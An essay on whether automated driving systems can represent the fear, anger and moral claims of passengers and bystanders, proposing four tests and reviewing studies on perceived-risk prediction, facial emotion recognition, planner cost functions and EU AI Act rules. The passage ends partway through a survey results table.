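# Can an AI System Represent the Emotional and Moral Responses of the People It Affects?

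## What is to be represented, and four tests for it

Companies and public bodies let software steer taxis, set fares, plan flight paths over houses and estimate what an injury is worth. Many of these programs score each possible action and pick the one with the best score. The people affected get frightened or angry, feel cheated, and sometimes want an apology, and these responses do not obviously reduce to a score. Whether a program can represent them, beyond storing a number labelled "distress", depends partly on engineering and partly on what "represent" means. It also depends on what there is to represent, which is several different things.

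Suppose an automated taxi is carrying one passenger through a city when a van pulls out. The taxi brakes hard and swerves, passing close to a cyclist but hitting nobody. Both the passenger and the cyclist are badly frightened. The cyclist then becomes furious and writes to the operating company to demand an apology and a change in how its cars pass bicycles. The passenger and the cyclist are both affected persons, meaning people who bear the result of the system's decision, whether or not they chose to use the system.

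The physical risk in this episode is the probability and severity of injury. It depends on speeds and distances, and would have been the same if the passenger had been asleep. The fear need not match the risk, since a safe manoeuvre can terrify a passenger, and a cyclist who never noticed the car feels no fear during a near miss. Anger differs from both because it needs someone to be angry with. The demand for redress can outlast the anger, or come from a calm person who thinks the company owes cyclists more room.

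### Fear and resentment

An emotional response is what a person feels about an outcome, such as fear, distress or relief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) illustrates the parts of such a response with a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous, has an unpleasant feeling, shows a typical facial expression and tends to flee, while the heart speeds up and attention narrows. Instruments can detect some of these parts, such as heart rate, much more easily than others. But Walter Cannon argued in 1929 that the visceral reactions in fear and anger are indistinguishable, and later research has not fully settled whether different emotions have different bodily profiles. A jump in the passenger's pulse may therefore show that something is wrong without showing what.

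One way to tell fear from anger is by what each is about. Philosophers separate the particular object of an emotion (the van, the swerve) from its formal object, the property a person attributes to that thing in feeling the emotion. On one common scheme, whose details are disputed, that property is danger for fear and a slight for anger. This is why people can ask whether an emotion is justified. Fear of the swerve is fitting if the swerve was dangerous, but a pulse can't be fitting or unfitting in this way.

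In a moral response, a person judges that someone has acted well or badly. Resentment, outrage and guilt are the usual examples. The response has an object, the thing done, and an addressee, the one who has to answer for it. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963), the classic treatment, compares two ways of having one's hand trodden on. The pain may be just as sharp if someone does it accidentally while trying to help as if they do it out of contempt, but only the contempt produces resentment of that kind and degree. For Strawson, resentment reflects a demand for goodwill or regard from other people, and it responds to evidence about whether they met that demand. Learning that he didn't mean to, or that he was pushed, can remove the resentment while leaving the injury unchanged.

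The same is true of the cyclist. If the company explains that the car swerved to avoid a child, much of the cyclist's anger may go, though this doesn't change how frightening the near miss was. If the cyclist instead learns that engineers had known for a year that the cars pass too close, and had left the setting alone because changing it slowed the service, the anger grows, even though the events on the road are the same. No sensor pointed at the cyclist during the near miss could have registered this difference, because it lies in other people's reasons.

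The addressee is harder to identify when a machine was steering. People blame a hurricane for a ruined harbour, or a cat for a broken vase, meaning only that it was the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) distinguishes this sense from interpersonal blame, which responds to a moral agent's objectionable conduct, attitude or character. A cyclist who shouts at the taxi may be blaming it only as a cause, like the cat, while a complaint to the company addresses a moral agent.

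Philosophers disagree about whether interpersonal blame is a judgement that the other person showed ill will, an emotion such as resentment, a change in one's intentions towards that person, or a form of protest. If blame doesn't require heated emotion, a system that looks for signs of agitation will miss the blame in a calm letter to a company, even though its writer may blame the company more seriously than someone who shouts.

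Strawson also describes an "objective attitude", which deliberately leaves out a person's moral responses and treats the person as something to be managed, handled, cured or trained. One can negotiate with someone seen wholly in this way, but not reason with them. A company that sends the cyclist a soothing message because such messages reduce follow-up letters has taken some account of the anger, but has not addressed the question it raised.

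### Stated cost, felt cost and claims

One measure of how bad the hard stop was for the passenger is the stated cost, the size of the loss as the person reports it in a survey, a bid or a demand. Economists usually ask for it in one of two forms. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to avoid a loss or obtain a good. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for bearing a loss. The passenger might pay £2 extra for a gentler ride yet want £10 to sit through another stop like the last one. This difference need not mean the passenger is confused, because the first question treats a gentle ride as something the passenger has to buy, while the second treats it as something the company has to pay the passenger to give up. The first amount is also limited by how much money the passenger has.

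Felt cost is how much worse the person's experience is, while the loss lasts and afterwards. It draws on the distinction Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) made in *Back to Bentham?* between "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in a choice, and "experienced utility", its pleasant or unpleasant quality, which people can report either live or from memory. Reports from memory contain systematic errors, which can lead people to prefer a worse option to a better one. People also make errors in forecasting. According to Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, they underestimate how far they will adapt to changed circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to at the moment. If the company surveys passengers thirty seconds after the stop, they will be attending to the stop. One may name a large sum and forget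 the stop by the weekend, while another may dismiss it in the survey and then avoid taxis for a year.

People care about things that never affect their mood, such as whether a company told them the truth. A measure of experience leaves those out, so it goes too far to treat felt harm as the real quantity and stated harm as a poor measurement of it.

Neither quantity determines what anyone is owed. A claim is a demand on someone that rests on a reason, such as a right or a promise, and not only on how strongly a person wants something. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argued that standards based solely on people's preferences give badly counterintuitive verdicts about how urgent their claims are. His example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. However strongly the man wants the monument, his claim on other people for help with it is weaker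 than a claim for help in getting enough to eat. Scanlon thought that people do use more objective criteria when they compare claims, but that the reasons for doing so seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. His observation about moral judgement is therefore well supported, but there is no agreed theory to justify it.

The same gap appears in the taxi example. A passenger late for a meeting might pay £50 for the car to squeeze past bicycles, but that gives the passenger no claim to the cyclists' safety margin. A courier who barely notices near misses presumably has the same claim to a safe distance as anyone else.

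### Cost functions

The place where any of this could enter the taxi's decisions is its cost function, the formula that turns each possible action into one number, which the system then minimises. A very simple one adds travel time and weighted discomfort:

$$C(a) = T(a) + w \cdot D(a)$$

$$a^* = \arg\min_a C(a)$$

Here $a$ is a possible way of driving the trip, $T(a)$ is how many minutes it takes, $D(a)$ is a discomfort score and $w$ is the weight on discomfort. The second line defines $a^*$ as the action with the lowest total. Suppose a brisk drive takes 10 minutes and scores 6 for discomfort, and a gentle one takes 12 minutes and scores 1. With $w = 0.2$ the totals are 11.2 and 12.2, so the taxi drives briskly. With $w = 0.5$ they are 13 and 12.5, so it drives gently. The choice changes at $w = 0.4$, where the totals are equal. The weight is the number of minutes of travel treated as equivalent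 to one point of discomfort, and somebody has to set it. They could base it on passengers' willingness to pay, but then any problems with stated costs would also affect the weight.

Engineers cannot measure fear directly, so in practice $D$ will be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Peak deceleration is an obvious candidate.

The cyclist does not appear in this function. An engineer could add a term for the cyclist's fear and another for the anger of people outside the car, though it is disputed whether moral responses can be added up this way. Claims are even harder to fit into it. An engineer can either give a claim a weight, which allows enough saved minutes to outweigh it, or turn it into a constraint that rules out certain actions before the comparison starts, such as passing within a metre and a half of the cyclist.

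### When an internal state represents something

Does $D$, then, represent the passenger's fear? On the loosest view it does so as long as it carries some information about it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, place this view at the first of three levels. At that level a person's heart rate represents their anxiety, and any activity inside a neural network represents the network's input. "Information" has an exact meaning here. The mutual information between an internal state $R$ and a feature of the world $z$ is

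$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

where $H(z)$ is the entropy of $z$, roughly how uncertain its value is on average, and $H(z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. If the deceleration figure makes it even slightly easier to guess whether the passenger is afraid, then $I(R, z)$ is above zero.

That is very easy to satisfy, because almost everything correlates with something. Deceleration also carries information about traffic density and the state of the brake pads. Shea (2018) explains in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that correlation alone cannot settle which of these a state is about, or give a good account of how the state could be wrong. Suppose the taxi monitors pulse instead, and pulse is high both in frightened passengers and in passengers who ran to catch the car. If a high reading represents everything that reliably produces it, then it represents "frightened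 or out of breath" and is correct every time. But the point of calling something a representation is that misrepresentation explains failure, as when a man misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock.

Shea's remedy is to bring in the system's task. Roughly, an internal state represents a condition when the correlation between the two directly explains how the system does what evolution, learning or design has fitted it to do. The cells that trigger the frog's tongue correlate with both small black things and nutritious flying objects. The second correlation directly explains why the mechanism was worth having, while the first explains it only given the further fact that small black things tend to be food. So, on Shea's account, nutritious flying objects are the better candidate for what the cells represent. If engineers tuned the taxi's discomfort score until passengers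 gave five stars, the score's correlation with stars explains its success, so it plausibly represents the likelihood of a good rating. Passengers' fear matters only to the extent that it lowers their ratings.

Shea also does not count a system as representing something if it merely reacts to a single nearby cue. A plant that closes its flowers when the temperature drops does not represent that it is evening, but it may if it also responds to light, because it then has two ways of detecting evening. A taxi that registers only deceleration seems more like the plant that responds only to temperature.

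Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns ideas of this kind into criteria for language models. A pattern of activity inside a model represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a model that wrongly marks the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation may be false, but it makes sense only if something inside the model can be right or wrong about parts of speech. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

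Not everyone would choose the same tests. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four jointly sufficient conditions for representation. They concern information and its role in producing behaviour, and do not include a capacity for error. Yetman also denies that representation requires success, since someone who always reads a map of Toronto with a reversed compass will reliably get lost but still has a map. Baker and colleagues do not consider stricter notions of representation more correct than looser ones, only suited to different research. That seems right, so the choice of tests should depend on the purpose. The purpose here is to find out whether people's responses make any difference to decisions about them, and a signal that changes nothing, or that nobody could ever show to be wrong, is not much use for that.

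### The four tests

Three of the following tests adapt these criteria, and the fourth comes from the literature on resentment and blame. Together, the four are a working standard for judging the cases that follow. None of these philosophers proposes them as a set, and someone with another purpose could reasonably choose a different standard.

1. *Tracking test:* does the system's variable vary with people's real responses, in new cases too?
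2. *Use test:* does that variable change what the system decides?
3. *Error test:* can the affected people show that the system is wrong, and is there a way to find out?
4. *Content test:* does the system represent what the response is about and whom it addresses, and not only its intensity?

The tracking test adds a requirement about new cases to Harding's information criterion. Shea has a good example of why this matters. Someone who has never come across a tree with forty-two rings can still count them and expect the tree to be forty-two years old, because the same reason connects rings with years in every such tree. A discomfort score that engineers fitted to commuters in one city may have no such reason connecting it to discomfort, in which case we can't predict how it will score a child or someone who was in a crash last month.

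The natural way to run the use test is to change the variable, hold everything else fixed and see whether the decision changes. Harding proposes an intervention of this type, which removes the information about one property from a model's activity and leaves the rest alone. Shea cites a surprising result from neuroscience. Researchers had widely assumed that a signal in the lateral intraparietal area of the brain was important, but when Katz and colleagues knocked it out in 2016, behaviour stayed the same. In the taxi's cost function, a discomfort term with a weight of 0.01 is visible in the code but will almost never alter a trip.

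The error test requires more than Harding does, which is only that error be possible in principle. If a company defines discomfort as whatever its discomfort model outputs, nothing a passenger says can count against the model. If the company never asks passengers, no errors will come to light, however it defines discomfort. Giving the affected people a role in identifying errors is a practical addition with no basis in the theory of representation. It is included because they have the evidence and the operator may have little reason to look for it.

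The content test matters most for moral responses. An anger score of eight out of ten could reflect anger at the taxi company, the van driver, or the city council that removed the cycle lane, and the right answer is different in each case. None of the four tests measures whether the system itself feels anything.

A device can pass some of these tests and fail others. A thermometer in the taxi's cabin, treated as a measure of how hot passengers feel, tracks that feeling fairly well for most people. It fails the use test until someone connects it to the air conditioning. Whether it passes the error test depends on whether there is some way to report that a reading is a bad guide to how a particular passenger feels, as when a passenger with a fever shivers at 22 degrees. The content test hardly applies, because feeling hot does not involve accusing anyone.

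Suppose the taxi company counts complaints and automatically lowers its cars' speed on any street that draws more than fifty in a month. The counter easily passes the use test, because the count changes how the cars drive. It tracks people's responses badly, because one resident can complain thirty times while cyclists who do not know which company owned the car do not complain at all. This also means it does only moderately well on the error test, since a street of frightened people who stay silent looks the same as a street of contented people until someone asks them. It fails the content test, because the cyclist's letter named an act, a company and a remedy, and the counter gives it the same value as a complaint about a sticky seat. The company could repair some of this by paying staff to read the letters and survey people along the route, but the staff would then be doing a good part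 of the representing.

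## Passengers' fear in automated cars

An engineer can put a term for passenger comfort into a car's planning software without asking a single passenger anything. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) has an example. Its planner earns reward for speed and for comfort, and the comfort part is

$$r_{\text{comf}} = -\left(w_a|\Delta a| + w_s|\Delta \delta_f|\right)$$

where $\Delta a$ is the change in acceleration from one moment to the next, $\Delta \delta_f$ is the change in steering angle, and $w_a$ and $w_s$ are weights. Sudden changes probably do unsettle people. But a car that follows a lorry very closely at constant speed gets a perfect score from this formula, however frightened the passenger is.

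Researchers who want something closer to fear often measure perceived risk, which is how dangerous a situation seems to a person, rather than the probability and severity of harm. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that perceived risk correlates with measures of collision risk that a planner can compute and limit. A safe manoeuvre can still terrify someone, however, so a developer who cares about such cases needs data from people. Perceived risk isn't quite fear, since a person can judge a manoeuvre dangerous while sitting calmly at a desk. Its advantage is that researchers can cheaply collect reports from thousands of people.

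### From ratings to a predicted curve

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, scripted 105 motorway events in simulation software. In each event, the car ahead brakes hard, another car merges in front and then brakes, a car moves over from the next lane, or the automated car has to merge into dense traffic. The researchers made a video of each event, cut it into six-second clips and recruited people online to watch. After each clip, viewers rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. Quality checks left 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people.

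A car replans its movements far more often than every six seconds, so the next step was to turn the ratings into a continuous curve. He and colleagues assumed that perceived risk rises quickly when something happens on the road and then dies away more slowly. In simplified form, the risk a viewer perceives at time $t$ is

$$r(t) = b(t) + \sum_i w_i \, k(t - \tau_i)$$

Here $b(t)$ is a baseline, $\tau_i$ is the time of a scripted manoeuvre such as the start of braking, $k$ is the shape of a single response and $w_i$ is its size. (The full method lets the shape differ between manoeuvres and combines the responses by a rule that depends on the type of event.) The times come from the script. The shapes come from a separate simulator study in which people reported perceived risk continuously with a handset. That leaves the baseline and the sizes, which an algorithm chooses so that the highest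 point of the curve in each clip comes close to the viewer's rating $y_n$ for that clip:

$$y_n \approx \max_{t \,\in\, \text{clip } n} r(t)$$

Suppose a viewer rates three successive clips 2, 7 and 3, and the car ahead starts braking two seconds into the second clip. The fitted curve stays near 2, climbs to about 7 shortly after the braking starts, and falls to about 3 by the start of the third clip. The values in between come from the assumed shape of the response, not from the viewer's ratings.

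Finally, the researchers trained a neural network to predict these curves from 36 measurements of the vehicles' motion, such as spacing, relative speed and how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. On events held out of training, the network's average error was 0.51 points, and its predictions correlated with the fitted curves at 0.81 on average. Two older models that compute perceived risk from the physics of the scene had average errors of 1.62 and 2.12 points, although the researchers had calibrated them on the same training events. The trained network needs no ratings, so a car could in principle run it on every trip.

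He and colleagues checked the curve fitting against continuous ratings that 25 people had given in the simulator. They took nine events that they had not used to set up the method and kept only the highest rating in each six-second stretch, plus the first and last ratings. Then they fitted a curve to those values and compared it with the full record. The mean error was 0.29 on the 0 to 10 scale. The mean rank correlation, which measures how far two curves agree about which moments were worse than others, was 0.72. In one event, the correlation was not statistically significant because the ratings had barely moved, but the error was only 0.27. Because a small error is easy to get when ratings change little, the correlation is the better evidence.

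This is a fairly good result for the curve fitting, but it doesn't test the network. The network's error of 0.51 is its distance from the fitted curves, not from anything a passenger reported at a given second, so any flaw in the fitting would carry over to the network without showing up in the error. All nine events were also of the same type, in which a merging car brakes. Nearly all the ratings came from people watching scripted motorway scenes on a screen, who did not feel the braking and could not have been hurt. He and colleagues therefore don't offer the results as estimates of how much risk passengers perceive in automated cars on real roads.

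When the researchers left one whole type of event out of training, the network's errors grew, partly because it started from the wrong baseline. For the merging car that brakes, predicted levels were off by 0.97 points on average, and this fell to 0.09 after the researchers added ten examples to the training data. The network therefore partly passes the tracking test. It seems to handle a new event of a familiar type, and it can adapt to an unfamiliar type, such as a swerve past a cyclist on a city street, if someone collects ratings for it first.

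Yang, Huang and Hu (2025) addressed two of these gaps in *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction*. Their 42 volunteers watched recordings of real driving on three screens and pressed keys from 0 to 4 as the perceived risk changed. The researchers sorted the volunteers by age, sex, driving experience and driving style so that the model could differ between groups. Perceived risk depended more clearly on acceleration than on speed, which suggests that a car could calm people by accelerating more gently without driving much more slowly. However, the volunteers were watching screens, and none had more than six years of driving experience. Sorting people by age and sex also wouldn't identify passengers who had recently been in a crash.

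### A short fright and a long unease

A single rating for a clip doesn't show how long the unease lasted. The invented figures below give one person's perceived risk for each second of two six-second clips.

| Clip | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s | Peak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fright | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Long unease | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

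Someone who follows the instruction to rate the most dangerous moment gives both clips a 6, although the total perceived risk in the second is two and a half times as high. Among their fitted curves, He and colleagues found a similar pair. In one clip the car follows another closely throughout, and in the other the car ahead brakes and the danger soon passes. The peaks were 5.41 and 5.11, but the averages over time were 5.41 and 2.78. If a planner penalises only peaks, these two clips receive nearly the same penalty, and the planner has little incentive to end the close following by dropping back.

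They also computed an index of how evenly the perceived risk is spread over a clip. They subtracted the clip's lowest value from the value at each moment, then divided the square of the mean by the mean of the squares. The index is close to 1 for steady unease and close to 0 for a brief spike. It is 0.75 for the invented clip with long unease and 0.23 for the one with a short fright. A planner could use this index with the average to avoid reducing total unease by concentrating it into one terrifying second.

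He and colleagues describe their ratings as consistent with duration neglect, but they had asked viewers to rate the worst moment, so the ratings would not have reflected duration in any case. Studies in which people rated a whole experience provide better evidence. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) defined duration neglect as little or no independent effect of duration on how people later evaluate an emotional episode. They showed 32 students pleasant and unpleasant plotless film clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier or an amputation. Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long. The students moved a slider throughout to report how they felt, and rated their overall pleasure or discomfort at the end. The extra length made little difference to the overall ratings, and its effect on moment-to-moment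 feeling explained that small difference.

Fredrickson and Kahneman suggested that people remember a few snapshots of an experience and average them, giving most weight to the most intense moment and the last one. This is the peak-end rule. They illustrated it with an earlier experiment in which participants judged series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly made every five minutes. Participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. The longer series has a higher sum (19 against 15) but a lower average of peak and end (6 against 8).

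The evidence that people neglect duration when they evaluate an experience is stronger than the evidence that peaks and endings matter most. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found that duration had essentially no effect on overall evaluations. The peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with those evaluations, but the plain average of all the moments correlated about as strongly.

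Star ratings at the end of a trip are therefore risky for a taxi company to optimise. After a frightening stretch of road, adding a slow extra kilometre on which the passenger is only mildly uneasy could raise the rating, even though the passenger would feel bad for longer. A measure that added up perceived risk over time would count the extra kilometre as making the trip worse. The overall rating isn't necessarily mistaken, though. A passenger who says how bad the trip was may simply mean how bad it got, and memory probably has more influence than the total on whether that passenger books again. Neither measure captures later distress, such as dread before the next ride.

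### Reading faces

A car company can't expect passengers to keep rating their comfort throughout a ride, because rating interrupts them. A cabin camera seems easier to use. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 32 people rode in a moving simulator that reproduced a drive recorded on a test track. The car drove either calmly or more aggressively, and it stopped at a stop sign with or without a pedestrian crossing. Participants reported their comfort continuously with a knob while a webcam filmed their faces and electrodes measured their skin conductance.

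The knob ratings showed clear discomfort during cornering and braking. The researchers analysed facial expressions only in the most uncomfortable condition, the aggressive stop for a pedestrian. They had usable recordings from 24 people. The others had given inconsistent ratings, or the software could not read their faces reliably because of glasses, a lowered head or skin tone. Fifteen of the 24 showed no detectable reaction, and the software classified eight of the other nine as happy. The software did not identify fear as anyone's dominant emotion, and fear made up 0.19 per cent of its accumulated confidence scores, less than any other emotion.

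The set-up may partly explain this result. The participants knew that nobody could be hit, the webcam sat above their eye level, eye-tracking glasses partly hid many faces, and the software is known to mistake fear for sadness or surprise. But when the researchers went through the videos themselves, they found no visible reactions that the software had missed. The result also seems to extend beyond this study. Two earlier studies that the researchers review found no fear either, one of them in more than 31,000 images of passengers in critical driving situations.

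The happy faces usually appeared after the pedestrian had crossed, and van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the smiles may show relief. If so, a planner that treated smiles as a sign of good driving would wrongly rate the braking that frightened people as good, because it also produced the smiles.

The idea behind such software goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that anger, fear, disgust, happiness, surprise and sadness each have a facial expression that all humans share. Ekman allowed for "display rules", learned habits of hiding or exaggerating feelings, which differ between cultures. On his view, a frightened person may keep a blank face even though fear has a universal expression. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues disputed this link between emotions and expressions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the evidence. They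 accepted that people smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they concluded that expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and that one facial movement, such as a scowl, can accompany several emotions or just concentration.

The simulator study can't settle this dispute, since a defender of Ekman can say that the participants were masking their fear or never felt much of it. The dispute matters less for the car, because a camera doesn't detect the fear on either account. How developers build the software is also a problem. The program in the simulator study was validated on a collection of nearly 30,000 internet pictures that forty people had labelled with emotions. Those labels record what onlookers thought a face showed, so a program can match them almost perfectly and still be wrong about what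 the people in the pictures felt.

### What skin conductance adds

Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active. The part of the nervous system that prepares the body for danger controls these glands, and people can't start or stop sweating at will, so a passenger's skin conductance may rise even when their face shows no fear. In the simulator, skin conductance differed between the calm and aggressive driving styles, although most participants' faces showed no such difference.

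A high reading doesn't show what is wrong, because skin conductance and pupil size each respond in much the same way to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and a heavy mental workload. The car might help a frightened passenger by leaving more space, but that would do nothing for one working on a difficult spreadsheet.

Van Elburg and colleagues trained a network to predict the position of the comfort knob. With acceleration data alone, 62.9 per cent of its predictions on test data fell within an accepted margin. Adding skin conductance raised this to 65.1 per cent but also slightly increased the average error, from 1.33 to 1.35 points. Conductance alone did worse than acceleration alone on both measures. It still carried some information, because when the researchers trained the network on conductance only and left out one person at a time, its predictions correlated positively with the knob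 position for all 14 people in that analysis. It is unclear how much conductance adds for a car that already has its own motion data, especially as every participant experienced the same recorded accelerations, which made motion an unusually good predictor.

He and colleagues compared their fitted curves with pupil size and heart rate in the nine simulator events. Pupils tended to widen 0.4 seconds before perceived risk rose, and heart rate followed about 2.5 seconds after it. But neither peak pupil size nor peak heart rate was significantly related to how high perceived risk got. With only nine events, the comparison could easily have missed a real relation, but for now these signals look more useful for detecting when perceived risk rises than for measuring how high it gets.

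### The European rule on inferring emotions

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The preamble gives reasons similar to Barrett's, including the systems' limited reliability and the variation in expressions between cultures and situations. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the European Commission's announcement that enforcement of the Act's prohibitions would begin on 2 August 2026, shared between the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

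A paying passenger in a robotaxi is normally neither at work nor at school, so the ban does not stop the operator from reading that passenger's face. The ban would apply if the operator scored its own safety drivers' moods, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside the banned settings, the Act requires anyone using emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, with some exceptions for criminal investigations. It also classes such systems as high-risk, which brings further duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendments, those duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, a statement by a digital-rights group, criticises the amended law for still permitting emotion recognition against migrants.

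The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. Systems that read emotions using cameras or skin electrodes clearly qualify. A network like the one He and colleagues built seems to fall outside the definition, because it predicts perceived risk from the movement of vehicles and doesn't measure the passenger. This protects privacy, but it also means the network makes the same prediction whoever the passenger is.

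### From a score to a driving decision

A prediction makes no difference to a passenger until a planner uses it. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, built an early version of the connection. They measured the pulse of four people driving through a simulated maze. Blood vessels in the fingers narrow when a person is startled or afraid, which makes the pulse wave smaller. A network learned to predict the size of the wave from the camera image alone, and this prediction became part of the reward for a simulated car:

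$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\tilde{r}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, for example for speed, $\tilde{r}$ is the predicted pulse signal, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With a suitable $\lambda$, the car learned faster than with either one alone. Changing $\lambda$ changes how the car learns to drive, so the signal passes the use test. However, McDuff and Kapoor wanted quicker learning and fewer crashes. The signal also came from people who were driving, and passengers, who can't steer, may be afraid at other moments.

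*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang et al., 2026) describes a planner that adapts a car's driving to an individual passenger. Its cost function has adjustable weights for speed, motion sickness and acceleration, and a fixed weight for collision risk. After a batch of trips, the program compares pairs of trips by the passenger's average emotion score and adjusts the weights to favour the kind of trip with the higher average. The method assumes that a car can measure a passenger's emotions and that passengers prefer the trip with the higher average score. The simulator results on faces make the first assumption doubtful if the score comes from a camera. The second would be wrong for a passenger who felt that one bad moment had spoiled the trip with the higher average.

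All the passengers were simulated, so the researchers could write their feelings as formulas. Average emotion scores improved in seven of nine cases. One passenger, Alice, had an emotion score that depended only on speed. In the version of Alice who gets motion sick easily, the adapted car drove faster and her score rose, but her average motion sickness doubled. The emotion score changed how the car drove but left out motion sickness, which a real passenger would have minded.

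Another simulated passenger, Zoey, likes speed until her sickness reaches a threshold, and then she hates the trip. In the version of Zoey most prone to sickness, one of four test trips crossed the threshold for about eight seconds, and her average score fell from 0.7 to −33. The size of the drop means little, because the researchers had written a penalty of at least 1,000 points into her formula. The crossing matters more, because no choice of weights can forbid the planner from crossing a threshold. Zoey therefore needs a constraint, like the one that could protect a cyclist's passing distance. Some real passengers are probably like Zoey, including people who would accept a slow trip but would never get into the car again after one bad scare.

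### Showing the car that it is wrong

These studies do less well on the error test. Researchers can look for mistakes, as He and colleagues did with their simulator data, but the passengers had little opportunity to point any out. Some of the data cleaning also works against passengers with unusual reactions. He and colleagues removed rating sequences that did not fit the group's pattern, and Van Elburg and colleagues excluded a participant whose scores looked unrealistic and who remarked afterwards that it was normal for a car to nudge a pedestrian. Some filtering is sensible because online studies attract people who click at random, but the same filter removes a person who really is terrified by something most people don't mind. A network trained on the remaining data will then look more accurate than it is.

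A company could fix much of this cheaply. It could give passengers a knob or button to report when they were frightened, compare the reports with the predictions, and look for the kinds of people and situations where the two differ. It would also have to ask some of the passengers who reported nothing whether they had been frightened.

The content test is harder to pass. A score of 7 out of 10 doesn't identify what the passenger is afraid of. He et al. analysed which measurements drove their network's predictions. Braking demand and closing speed had more influence while perceived risk was rising, and spacing and the car's own speed had more while it was falling. This could help an engineer see why a score went up. However, it explains only how the network arrives at its prediction, and a passenger may be afraid of something that isn't among the 36 measurements.

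In the simulator, the aggressive driving style reduced passengers' comfort about twice as much when a pedestrian was crossing, although the car braked in the same way. Van Elburg and colleagues attribute this to what would have happened if the car had failed to stop. Some passengers may have been afraid for the pedestrian, which is different from the weight that some planners give to the pedestrian's own risk. Others may have been angry that the car braked so late, which would be a moral response that the knob has no separate setting for.

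Finding out why a passenger was afraid requires a conversation with them. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) includes interview questions about any moment when riders felt nervous, covering what triggered it, whether the car gave a warning, how they reacted and whether it changed their opinion of robotaxis. A rider who was startled because the screen didn't show that the car had seen a pedestrian needs a better display. A rider who thinks the company lets its cars drive too fast near crossings has a complaint about the company, which gentler braking on the next trip would not resolve.

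## People outside the car

A taxi company can ask its passengers how a ride felt, since it has their contact details and they have some reason to answer. A cyclist near the taxi is usually gone before anyone can ask. The cyclist never agreed to the ride, yet may bear more of the physical risk than the passenger. Researchers first approached this problem by asking the public what an automated car should do in a crash. Later they tried to calculate how the car's driving affects the particular people around it.

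### What onlookers say a car should do

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 US residents, conducted in 2015. The article appears with explanatory notes in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*. Most questions were about a car that could save pedestrians only by killing its passenger. In the first survey, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

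People were much less keen to buy such a car. The third survey asked participants to imagine riding with a family member and rate how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them to minimise casualties and 50 for one that would protect them even if it killed ten or twenty pedestrians. Participants in later surveys also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to buy the protective car while hoping other people buy the self-sacrificing one. A manufacturer that set its rules by what its customers would buy would probably build the protective car, since pedestrians have no say in the purchase.

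The Moral Machine, which Awad and colleagues described in 2018, put this kind of question to many more people. Visitors to its website chose between two possible outcomes of a crash, shown in pictures, and the site collected millions of these decisions. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) adapted the pictures to test whether people's answers depend on where they imagine themselves. In its largest experiment, 128 people in a Danish laboratory each judged 28 dilemmas three times, as an observer, a passenger and a pedestrian. Some had up to a minute for each decision and others had under five seconds. The table gives the share of decisions that sacrificed the pedestrians.

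| Imagined role | Up to a minute | Under five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 43% | 32% |
| Observer | 50% | 39% |
| Passenger | 58% | 55% |

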